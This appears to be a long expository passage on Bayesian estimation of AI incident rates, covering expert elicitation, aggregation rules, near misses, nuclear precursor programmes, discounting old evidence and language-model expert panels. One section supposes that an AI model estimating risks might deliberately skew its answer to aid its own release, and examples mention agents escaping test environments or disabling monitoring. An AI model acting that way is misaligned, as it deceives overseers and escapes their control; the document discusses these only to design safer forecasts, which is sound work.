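Forecasters should publish the questions and the individual answers, whichever protocol they use. This is uncommon even where public money is at stake. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for Britain's health service. Of these, 23 included expert elicitation, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method.

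### Why the averaging rule matters for rare events

If two experts put the chance of an event at 40% and 60%, the arithmetic mean is 50% and the geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 49%. The two means can differ much more for rare events. If the experts say 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 per developer-year, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 20 and the geometric mean is 1 in 100.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the experts is right and the forecaster can't tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are making noisy guesses at the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Both means handle very low estimates poorly. Lowering the second estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million barely changes the arithmetic mean but cuts the geometric mean to about 1 in 3,200. If any expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the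 others answer.

It is better to keep both views and update their probabilities as evidence comes in, as with the mixture priors described earlier. Suppose each of the two rates starts with a 50% probability. After fifty developer-years without an incident, the higher rate has a probability of 0.7%, and the average rate falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 590. If there is one incident in that time, the higher rate has a probability of 41%, and the average is about 1 in 24. A forecaster who had kept only the 1 in 20 average would not know how far to move it in either case.

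A mixture can combine the experts' full distributions in the same way. Averaging the endpoints of their ranges is a common but bad shortcut. If one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints produces 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give this example in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, which also has the largest relevant data set. It covers 49 studies since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 questions from their own fields with known answers. Cooke and colleagues compared three forecasts for each question:

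- the average of the experts' medians;
- the median of their combined distribution, with equal weights;
- the median of their combined distribution, with more weight on experts who had scored well.

They describe the second and third forecasts as 46% and 65% improvements on the first because the first forecast's error was typically 1.46 times the second's and 1.65 times the third's. This means the second and third had errors about 32% and 39% smaller than the first. Most of the gain came from combining distributions, which any panel can do. Moving from equal to performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%.

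A study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included a question that closely resembles estimating an incident rate. It asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200, or 1.8%. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

To estimate the chance of an incident in the next developer-year, a forecaster needs the mean of the combined distribution, which can be several times the median when opinions are skewed. These results therefore don't justify reporting the median. The forecaster should carry the whole mixture through the calculation and average only at the end.

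### When more experts make the average worse

Averaging usually works because large errors in opposite directions cancel out, but they may not cancel if a few are enormous. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) looked at 40 panels of at least ten experts, with 10,189 forecasts in all. Cooke measured each error relative to the true value, so a forecast of 30 for a true value of 10 has an error of 2. The distribution of errors was fat-tailed, meaning that larger and larger errors kept appearing as Cooke added forecasts, so the average error did not settle down.

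In these panels, the average of the experts' medians had a mean error of about 23,000 times the true value. Using the best-calibrated expert's median gave a mean error of 6.3 times the true value. The first figure is so large partly because the forecast missed one tiny true value by eight orders of magnitude. But the running average of the errors kept growing even after Cooke removed every true value below 0.1.

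Cooke (2026) concludes in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that analysts should not average experts' point estimates. Adding experts or making the panel more diverse made the averaged point forecasts worse, but improved the panel's calibration when experts gave distributions. These relationships were weak in the 2025 data, so they are a poor guide to exactly how many experts to invite, but they do support asking each expert for a range.

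Other research finds thinner tails. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* finds that people's errors mostly follow distributions between the normal and one with slightly fatter tails than the double exponential. Averages do converge in that range, and the paper suggests averaging the mean and the median. The findings may differ partly because Cooke divides each error by the true value, which magnifies errors on small quantities. Relative error is the relevant measure for incident forecasts, because the true rates are close to zero and a tenfold error matters however small the rate.

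### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Cooke's classical model sets the weights by testing the experts. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for about ten quantities whose true values the forecaster knows or will soon learn. An expert's accuracy score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance.

With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss one true value scores about 0.7. The score falls to about 0.10 for four misses, two on each side of the ranges, and to about 0.000005 for eight, four on each side. The model multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow distributions, but the second varies much less between experts. An expert with four misses would therefore get thousands of times the weight of one with eight. These figures depend on an approximation that is rough with only ten questions, but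 the difference between those two experts is clear without precise figures.

The comparison of errors above may overstate the advantage of performance weights, because the same questions were used to set the weights and measure the errors. For a fairer test, Cooke and colleagues set the weights on 80% of each study's questions and scored the combined distributions on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about once in five million times.

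That test still uses the classical model's own scoring system. Most of the advantage came from narrower distributions, while calibration was slightly worse, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. The size of the advantage depended mainly on whether the panel had at least one very good expert. Nane and Cooke found that combinations based on a different scoring rule were competitive with the classical model on both calibration and error.

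In 2017, Wilson raised a deeper objection, that high scores may be luck. To check this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members. The shuffled panels differed from the real ones, and differences that large would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring if skill did not persist from one question to the next.

Known-answer questions are better at identifying experts whose ranges are too narrow than at finding those with the best central estimates. In a study of ice sheets that Nane and Cooke analysed, the choice of question explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, and the choice of expert explained under 2%. Cooke found a similar pattern across the 40 larger panels, except that whether the truth fell inside the 90% range depended more on the expert than on the question. Identifying ranges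 that are too narrow is still valuable for a prior, because the width of the range determines the prior's strength.

For AI incidents, the difficulty is finding suitable questions. They need numerical answers that the experts don't already know and can't look up. The ideal is the same quantity at another time. In one study of antibiotic resistance that Soares and colleagues describe, the ten test questions asked about the same resistance rates in earlier periods. Serious AI incidents have no such history, so the forecaster has to use relatives of the target:

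| Possible question | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents of a given kind an incident database will add next quarter | Knowledge of what gets recorded | The count depends on where the editors search |
| In how many of 10,000 test runs an agent broke a stated rule, from an evaluation about to be published | Judgement of rare behaviour | Tests may not resemble real use |
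| How much money Americans will report losing to cybercrime next year | Judgement of real harm | Most of the loss may not involve AI |
| What score a new model will get on a hacking test | Knowledge of AI capabilities | A score is not a harm |

The second kind of test question is probably the most useful, because it can cover events as rare as the incidents themselves. Testing experts only on questions about AI hacking scores would favor those who understand AI progress, and they may not be good judges of harm. If a forecaster can find only capability questions, it is safer to weight the experts equally.

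### Nine experts on a ransomware gang

The most detailed attempt to question experts about AI harms so far concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and the cyber-risk study that Murray, Quarks and colleagues published the same year applies it:

1. Choose attack scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method.
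2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, from past cases and threat reports.
4. Choose tests that measure the relevant AI abilities.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI could solve test tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by computer simulation into a distribution of yearly losses.

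Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of successful attacks a year, which is an incident rate. If 100 gangs each made 20 attempts a year and 5% succeeded, the rate would be 100 a year. A forecaster could therefore use the method without the damage factor to centre a prior for the incident rate.

Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, but human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one, in which a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated each of the scenario's ten factors at five levels of AI ability, defined by the hardest task the AI could solve in a set of hacking problems (Cybench) or real software flaws (BountyBench). Each of these 50 estimates included a low value, a high value, a best guess and a confidence level, so every expert supplied 200 numbers in the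 first round. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters and answered again.

The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Only their disagreement over quantities grew as the AI's assumed ability increased. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

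Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This suggests that a range of a given width means different things from different experts, though it doesn't test their accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. One expert put a factor at a third of its level without AI, and another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI ability. Each expert had 50 estimates to make, so some of this may be due to fatigue.

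The simulation handles disagreement well in one respect, because each run draws all the factors from a single expert's answers. Suppose one expert thinks AI leaves four factors unchanged and another thinks it triples each of them. Their estimates of total risk are 1 and 81 times the level without AI, and the average is 41. Drawing each factor separately from a randomly chosen expert would give an average of only 16, because it would hide that the second expert thinks AI raises every factor.

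The curve that Murray and colleagues use for quantities is less suitable as a prior because it has a fixed upper limit. A forecaster who reused it could never learn that the true value was above that limit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the most extreme losses, and they do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe found further problems with this kind of model. Ten factors have 45 pairwise correlations, and most current models assume they are all zero. But an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The scenarios chosen for these models cover only some of the ways to cause harm, so the totals may be lower limits on the risk. Participants also thought that expert judgment was partly making up for poor tests, since benchmark scores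 do not translate directly into what an attacker can do.

The workshop's main suggestion was to build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most. That result would help a regulator choose between safeguards, but it wouldn't help an insurer who needs to know the level of risk.

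### Language models as experts

Human panels are slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz (2026), a typical three-round study takes three to four months, and the 1990 study of five American reactors questioned several hundred experts over several years. Their paper, *Scalable Delphi*, replaces the experts with language models. Five copies of a model each receive a different professional background, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. They read the same evidence and give estimates with reasons. Another copy summarises the answers, and the five then revise their estimates.

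To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from other agents' scores. They repeated this for each agent on three benchmarks. With two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average score.

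The panels' ranges were much less reliable, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. An average error of five points would also be useless for an event with a 1% chance. The test shows that language models contain a lot of information about how AI systems compare. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels lost most of their accuracy, and the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks.

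For harms, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare the models with people. In an earlier study, two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated the chance that criminals could develop malware with AI's help. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by only 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by about 13. In the ransomware study, both models came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for the number of attackers or attacks. The human experts also had difficulty estimating those numbers, so the models agreed least with the panel on the estimates where a forecaster most needs help.

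Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate a panel of five experts. The panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of some quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

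Using models does make it easy to find out why answers differ. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of the typical ransom were strangely low, and their reasoning showed that most had misread the question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel had started from the product of the two, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. Testing a draft questionnaire on a language model before sending it to experts is useful even for someone who distrusts the model's estimates.

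Five experts simulated with the same model provide less information than five independent experts. In the first round of the ransomware study, changing the expert's background shifted a model's estimates by 2.4 percentage points on average, while switching to another model shifted them by 4.8. After the panel had seen a summary of its own answers, the difference between backgrounds fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A forecaster who treated the final spread as uncertainty would get a far too confident prior. It is safer to count each base model as at most one expert, however many backgrounds it is given, and to use its first-round answers.

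Language models can also write priors directly. Jackson and colleagues discuss AutoElicit, a method from Capstick and colleagues in which a language model generates priors for the coefficients of a statistical model, and experts can add what they know in ordinary language. It was tested on structured problems such as classifying patients, where researchers can eventually use data to check whether a prior helped. The quantities in an AI risk model are vaguer, and such a check may never be possible. Selby and colleagues found that language models can produce informative priors, but the priors differed between models and were biased towards situations that are common in the training data. New kinds of AI incident are by definition uncommon in that data.

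### AI systems that estimate their own risks

Another worry is that the systems giving the estimates are of the same kind as those that might cause the harm, a problem Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. Models might share a mistaken view of what AI can do, perhaps because their training data describe older systems. They would then make the same error about themselves and one another without any bad intent, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. A more capable model might also recognise that its answer could affect whether its developer may release it, and deliberately skew the answer.

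The comparisons so far do not show a consistent bias in AI's favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower total risks than the human experts, but Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher chances of successful malware development than either human panel on average. This is only limited reassurance, because the models were estimating the effects of hypothetical AI systems in research studies, and a model might understate risks only when a real release is at stake.

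Forecasters can reduce the problem by using models from several developers and leaving out any model whose release depends on the result. They can also include questions with known answers, where too low an answer would make AI look safer than it is, and check whether the models' errors tend to be low. This would catch a constant bias, but not one triggered only by signs that the answer matters.

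Jackson and colleagues point out that policymakers may also distrust an AI system's estimate even when it is as accurate as a person's. For serious incidents, it is reasonable to let language models test the questions and look for missing evidence, and to give their estimates a small weight in the mixture. People should decide how strong the final prior is, because the models' stated ranges have so far been their least reliable answers.

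## Updating on incidents, near misses and test results

Updating a Gamma prior takes only two additions. It is harder to decide which evidence counts as new and how long it stays relevant.

### Rules to fix before the first update

Suppose a forecaster follows five AI developers, starting from an expert prior of Gamma(2, 40), which has a mean of 0.05 incidents per developer-year. Five years pass without an incident, and one occurs in the sixth. The usual rule then gives an estimate of 3/70, or 0.043, while a rule that gives old evidence less weight, explained below, gives 0.064. Both rules are defensible, so a forecaster who chooses between them after the incident can make the risk look about 50% higher. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing their rule before the first update.

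The forecaster should also update on fixed dates, whether or not anything has happened. Otherwise they may forget to count periods without incidents, which makes the estimate too high. If the forecaster had ignored the five quiet years and entered only the sixth, the estimate would have been 3/45, or 0.067.

The forecaster should also name in advance the data source and whoever will decide borderline cases. Incident databases keep adding past events, so the forecaster should save a dated copy at every update and enter late additions under the year the incident happened. If the database's editors start searching more widely, they will catch a larger share of incidents, so the forecaster will have to change the correction for under-reporting.

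The closing date on the experts' evidence file prevents most double counting, but some experts know things that aren't in the file. For example, an employee of one developer might give a high estimate because of an unpublished break-in that the company discloses a year later. The prior already reflects the break-in, so updating on the disclosure would count it twice. The forecaster could avoid this by asking each expert for a confidential list of the incidents they relied on and leaving those incidents out of later updates.

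### Discounting old evidence

The usual rule assumes a constant rate, so a quiet year with primitive chatbots counts as much as a quiet year with autonomous agents. A simple correction is to multiply both parameters by a factor d, between zero and one, before adding each year's data. After a year with n incidents in exposure T:

a becomes d × a + n

b becomes d × b + T

Multiplying a and b by d leaves the mean, a/b, unchanged but widens the distribution. If d is 0.7, the standard deviation rises by about 20% before the new data are added. The wider distribution allows for the chance that the rate has changed since last year.

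In the example, five quiet years at d = 0.7 reduce a from 2 to 0.34 and b from 40 to 20.6. The estimate falls to 0.016, compared with 0.031 without discounting. The incident in year six then adds 1 to a, which is so small by then that the estimate nearly quadruples. An incident that becomes known three years late adds only 0.7³, or 0.34, to a.

The drifting-rate model that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted to reactor accidents uses a rule of this kind. Its yearly factor was 0.814 for their ten core meltdowns but 0.684 for a longer list that includes other types of accident. Evidence therefore loses half its weight in 3.4 years on the first list and in 1.8 years on the second. If the factor depends this much on the definition of an accident, forecasters should not use either figure for AI. Serious AI incidents are too rare to estimate the factor from them, but a forecaster can test several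 values on a more common type of incident, such as minor break-ins by agents, and keep the value that would have best predicted each year's incidents.

Discounting can push the estimated rate towards zero over a long run of quiet years, however dangerous the experts thought the technology was. In each quiet year, a shrinks by 30% and no new incidents are added to it, while b still gains new exposure. After 20 quiet years in the example, the estimate is about 0.0001, and a single incident in the next year would multiply it by more than 600. The same mechanism produced the 44-fold jump after Fukushima.

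The remedy is to let the estimate drift back towards the expert prior, Gamma(a₀, b₀), instead of simply losing information:

a becomes d × a + (1 − d) × a₀ + n

b becomes d × b + (1 − d) × b₀ + T

| Rule | After five quiet years | After one incident in year six | After 20 quiet years instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| d = 0.7 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.0001 |
| d = 0.7, drifting back to Gamma(2, 40) | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.035 |

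The last figure shows that the remedy can go too far. The estimate can never fall below 0.035, even though a true rate of 0.035 would give only a 3% chance of 100 developer-years without an incident. Drifting back to a weaker prior with the same mean is a reasonable compromise. With Gamma(0.5, 10), the estimate settles at about 0.019 during a long period without incidents.

None of these rules includes an expected direction of change, but the forecaster can add one using the experts' answers about whether the risk is rising. If the experts expect the rate to grow by 20% a year, the forecaster can also divide the old b by 1.2 at each update, which raises the mean by 20% before the new data arrive. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's model has a term for such growth. In the example with d = 0.7 and no drift back, the estimate after the first quiet year would be 0.049 instead of 0.042.

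### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not, such as an agent that breaks out of its test environment and reaches a company's network before an engineer stops it. Near misses are more common than incidents, so they provide evidence sooner. The incident rate is then the product of two quantities:

incident rate = rate of near misses × chance that one escalates

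The rate of near misses and the chance that a near miss escalates each have their own prior. Suppose there are eight near misses in 10 units of exposure and none escalates. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimated rate of near misses is 8.5/10, or 0.85 per unit. If the experts' prior for the chance of escalation is Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5%, the update gives Beta(1, 27), with a mean of 3.6%. Multiplying the estimated rate by this mean gives about 0.03 serious incidents per unit. If one of the eight had escalated, the estimate would have been about 0.06.

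More near misses raise this estimate, but less than proportionally, because each one that causes no harm is also evidence that escalation is unlikely. Eighty near misses without an escalation would give an estimate of 0.08, less than three times the estimate from eight.

Near misses can lower the estimated incident rate. Suppose the forecaster had good reason to expect 0.8 near misses per unit, and eight then occur in 10 units, as expected. The estimated incident rate was 0.8 × 5%, or 0.04, and after eight harmless outcomes it is 0.8 × 3.6%, or 0.029. Lewis (1984) found the same effect for reactors in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*. Lewis took a simplified version of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's estimates as the prior and updated it on the number of recorded near misses, none of which had led to a core melt. The estimated probability of a melt fell by a factor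 of two to four.

The result depends heavily on how likely experts think a near miss is to escalate into an incident. With a Beta(1, 99) prior on that probability, the eight near misses give 0.008 instead of 0.03. But experts may find the probability of escalation easier to judge than the incident rate, because they can study what stopped each near miss. If an agent failed only because a password had expired the day before, a 5% probability of escalation is surely too low for that case.

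### Reactor near misses since 1969

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has the longest experience with this approach. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, on the advice of a committee that had reviewed the 1975 study. The NRC calls near misses "precursors". Its analysts take a plant's event tree, mark what failed, and calculate the remaining chance of core damage. When one reactor at the South Texas plant lost grid power in July 2024, for example, they put that chance at four in a million.

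Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports from nuclear plants. Analysts screened out 141, examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. An inspection identified a tenth precursor. An event usually counts as a precursor if it raises the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. The programme is still running, and the NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

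Adding up the chances of core damage from all precursors and dividing by reactor-years gives an estimated accident rate. According to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, the first study reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated 23 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, extra safeguards and fewer linked failures.

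The American record of one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years is a rough check on both estimates. The first implies nearly nine accidents in that time, and the second implies 0.6. The first was therefore much too high as a long-run forecast, though owners changed many plants after Three Mile Island. The second fits the record well, but so would a rate several times higher or lower. The second estimate was also three times the 1975 study's main estimate, so two years of near misses moved the figure in what looks like the right direction. Accidents alone could not have done so until much later.

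The method has a known upward bias, at least in theory, and double counting is one possible cause. Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, its only backup generator is out of order 1% of the time, and an accident requires both at once. The true accident rate is then 0.0005 a year, which an analyst can get by adding a 1% chance of an accident for every power cut. If the analyst also adds the chance of a power cut during every generator failure, the estimate doubles. An AI forecaster could make the same mistake by counting both escape attempts that a working monitor stopped and monitor failures during which no agent tried to escape. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares simple addition with three alternative formulas on data from 1990 to 1993, but the comparison doesn't show which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true accident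 rate. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) developed a Bayesian alternative in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*.

Counting all near misses equally would be worse. Of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Similarly, a hundred AI agents that tried to open a forbidden website may matter less than one that obtained an administrator's password. Someone forecasting AI incidents should therefore estimate each near miss's chance of escalating, or at least sort near misses into a few grades.

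Screening rules also have to stay the same for counts from different years to be comparable. The NRC's reports list 63 precursors for 1987 and 32 for 1988, but that drop overstates the improvement. In 1987 analysts had begun to separate out events below one in a million, and only 33 of that year's 63 were above that threshold. Sattison concludes that the rules and models changed too often for the reports to show an overall trend in risk.

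The programme works because the law requires plants to report, penalties are severe, and the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". AI developers have no comparable inspectors, and California's incident reports will reach the public only as anonymised totals. Forecasters also lack an accepted event tree for incidents such as an agent's escape, so for some time experts will have to estimate the chances of escalation using their own judgement. Companies could still apply the method internally, because they can see their own near misses.

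### From test results to real use

Developers can also test for dangerous behaviour before release, but a test with 1,000 queries will usually miss behaviour that occurs once in a million queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from small tests to much larger numbers of queries.

Jones and colleagues first estimate the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour. A model may refuse a question about making chlorine gas when asked once, but give instructions once or twice when asked thousands of times. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they study how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

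Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest success probability among a set of queries shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant ratio with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries works once in a million attempts (10^−6), and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps doing so, it will be −2.67 for 10,000 queries and −1.78 for 100,000, so the most dangerous of 100,000 queries would work about 1.7% of the time. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

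In tests on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. When it forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests, 72% were. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

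The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. Many of those misses probably concern probabilities too small to matter, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. Even so, a forecaster should treat such an extrapolation as weak evidence. A Gamma distribution with 72% of its probability within a factor of ten of its median has a shape parameter a of about 0.4. With 86% in that range, a is about 0.6. So an extrapolation this accurate carries about as much information as half an observed event.

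Suppose a test result implies that an agent will try to disable its monitoring ten times a year across all users, and experts think one attempt in 1,000 would lead to a serious incident. The estimated incident rate is then 0.01 a year, and Gamma(0.5, 50) is a suitable prior. A real incident in the first year would nearly triple the estimate, to 0.029. The prior should be even weaker if the experts are unsure about the one-in-1,000 figure.

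Models may also behave differently in use than in tests, a possibility Jones and colleagues did not study. Their test queries and their larger sets came from the same source, whereas criminals change their requests when a model refuses them. The larger sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, and far smaller than the billions of queries that popular models receive. For power-seeking and similar behaviour, they used multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that a model's answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that lab results cannot show how AI systems will interact with users or with one another. The Hugging Face break-in arose from messages between agents, and a test that samples one query at a time would be unlikely to reveal such a risk.

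Touzet and colleagues want risk models to take in test results along with incidents, which is sensible if the forecaster gives the tests less weight. For ordinary trial runs, experts could estimate what fraction of an hour of real use each hour of testing is worth. If they estimate a tenth, 1,000 hours of testing without an incident add 100 hours of exposure. Runs in which testers deliberately provoke a model should fail more often than ordinary use, so they fit better in the near-miss calculation, as evidence about whether safeguards hold once something has gone wrong.

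### One company's record, the industry's and the experts'

An insurer covering a single AI developer has that developer's own record, the records of other developers and the opinions of people who know the company. Banks face the same problem with operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, human error and failed computer systems. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009) explain in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* why no single source is enough. A bank has too few large losses of its own, and other banks differ in size. Both kinds of record are biased towards survivors because they leave out many companies that collapsed. Expert scenarios fill the gaps but are very subjective.

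Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009) combined the three sources in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, but that model could be too sensitive to the experts' opinions. Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007) proposed a more robust one in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data and Expert Opinions*. The industry's record supplies the prior. The bank's own losses update it in the usual way, and so does the expert's estimate, which the model treats as a noisy measurement of the bank's true rate. If the true rate is λ, the expert's number has a Gamma distribution with mean λ and a standard deviation that is a fixed fraction of λ. The posterior density is then proportional to

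λ^ν × e^(−ωλ − φ/λ)

Losses raise ν, years of exposure raise ω, and a higher expert estimate raises φ. The φ term penalises rates far below that estimate.

In their example, the industry prior has a mean of 0.5 losses a year and about as much weight as seven years of data. One expert says 0.7, with a standard deviation of half the true rate. Lambrigger and colleagues simulated 15 years of losses at a true rate of 0.6, and the first four years happened to have none. Their formula gives these estimates:

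| Sources used | After 4 years, no losses | After 15 years, ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| Own losses only | 0 | 0.67 |
| Own losses and industry data | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Both, and an expert who says 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Both, and an expert who says 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The experts help most when data are scarce. Even the expert whose estimate of 0.4 is a third too low improves the combined estimate after four years, because the lucky start had pulled the other sources even lower. By year 15, the estimate from industry data and the bank's own losses is slightly more accurate without either expert. However, this is only one simulated record, and both experts are wrong by much less than a factor of ten.

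The model also assumes that experts are right on average and form their opinions without regard to the bank's own losses. If an expert has already lowered their estimate after four quiet years, those years count twice. In the model, enough experts would determine the rate exactly, but Lambrigger and colleagues doubt this would happen in practice because experts' errors tend to be correlated. It is safer for AI developers to combine the panel's opinions into one before entering it in the model.

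### Checking whether the data contradict the prior

The updating rule works the same way even when the data contradict the prior, so the forecaster needs a separate check for conflict. Evans and Moshonov (2006) describe one in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*. The prior implies a probability for every possible count of incidents. The forecaster adds up the probabilities of the actual count and of every count that is equally or less likely. If the total is very small, the prior and the data conflict. AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school, recommends a similar check to managers of test programmes.

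For the expert prior in the earlier mixture example, Gamma(5, 100), and 10 units of exposure, the probabilities are:

| Incidents in 10 units | Probability under the prior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 or more | 2% |

Three incidents would therefore be a clear warning that the prior is too low. The check is much slower to reveal a prior that is too high. With the same prior, the chance of seeing no incidents would fall to 5% only after 82 units.

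Evans and Moshonov stress checking the model for the data before checking the prior, because a flaw in the model can look like a bad prior. If three independent incidents occur over 10 units, the chance that all of them fall in the same unit is one in 100. A forecaster who sees all three in one unit should suspect a single outbreak. If the outbreak is counted as one event, its probability under the prior is 38%, which gives no reason to doubt the experts. A sudden improvement in reporting can also cause a false alarm about the prior.

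If there are enough data to outweigh the prior, a real conflict between them is harmless. The easiest way to check this is to repeat the calculation with the Jeffreys prior. After three incidents in 10 units, the expert prior gives 0.073 and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.35, so the conflict matters a great deal. After 300 incidents in 1,000 units, they give 0.28 and 0.30, a difference that would affect few decisions.

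Evans and Moshonov argue that a prior should be tested against the data even if it honestly expresses an expert's beliefs, though some statisticians see no need for this. Their reason is that other people will use the results and should know if the prior and the data conflict, even if the expert keeps the prior. This argument is strong in the case of AI forecasts, because companies and regulators may use them without ever meeting the experts.

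### When to widen the prior and when to ask again

If the check gives a probability between 1% and 5%, and neither clustering nor reporting explains it, widening the prior is usually enough. Halving both parameters turns Gamma(5, 100) into Gamma(2.5, 50), which has the same mean but half the strength. After three incidents in 10 units, the estimate is 0.092 instead of 0.073. The forecaster should fix the cut-off and the amount of widening in advance, since otherwise the data would influence both the prior and the update. A mixture prior makes a similar adjustment automatically. These cut-offs are conventions, and a 5% limit applied to 20 sound priors will produce about one false alarm on average.

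Below 1%, the experts have probably misunderstood something, and the forecaster should question them again. Whatever the count, an incident that happened in a way no expert had considered also justifies a new round, because it suggests that their estimates left out part of the risk. So does a large change in how people use AI, such as companies giving agents control of payments. Even without such events, a new round every year or so makes sense while the technology is changing this quickly.

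The second round needs a new evidence file with a new closing date, and its prior replaces the earlier prior and any updates to it. Suppose the experts read about the three incidents and settle on Gamma(4.5, 30), with a mean of 0.15. A forecaster who then added the same three incidents and 10 units of exposure would count them twice and get a mean of 0.19. Any first-round forecasts that have come due can serve as questions with known answers.

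### New model generations

A yearly discount suits gradual change, but AI developers release new models in steps. When a new generation arrives, the forecaster can apply a single larger discount, based on how relevant the experts think the old record is. That judgment should depend on what the new model can do that the old one couldn't, and whether the same safeguards still apply.

Suppose the original prior was Gamma(2, 40), and 60 units without an incident have updated it to Gamma(2, 100), with a mean of 0.02. The experts think evidence from the old model should count a quarter as much for the new one. Multiplying both parameters by 0.25 gives Gamma(0.5, 25), which is wider but still has a mean of 0.02. That mean would be too optimistic if the old model was safe mainly because it was incapable. Adding back three-quarters of the original prior gives Gamma(2, 55), with a mean of 0.036. If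 the new model then has one incident in its first 10 units, the estimate rises to 0.046, compared with 0.027 for a forecaster who kept the old record at full weight.

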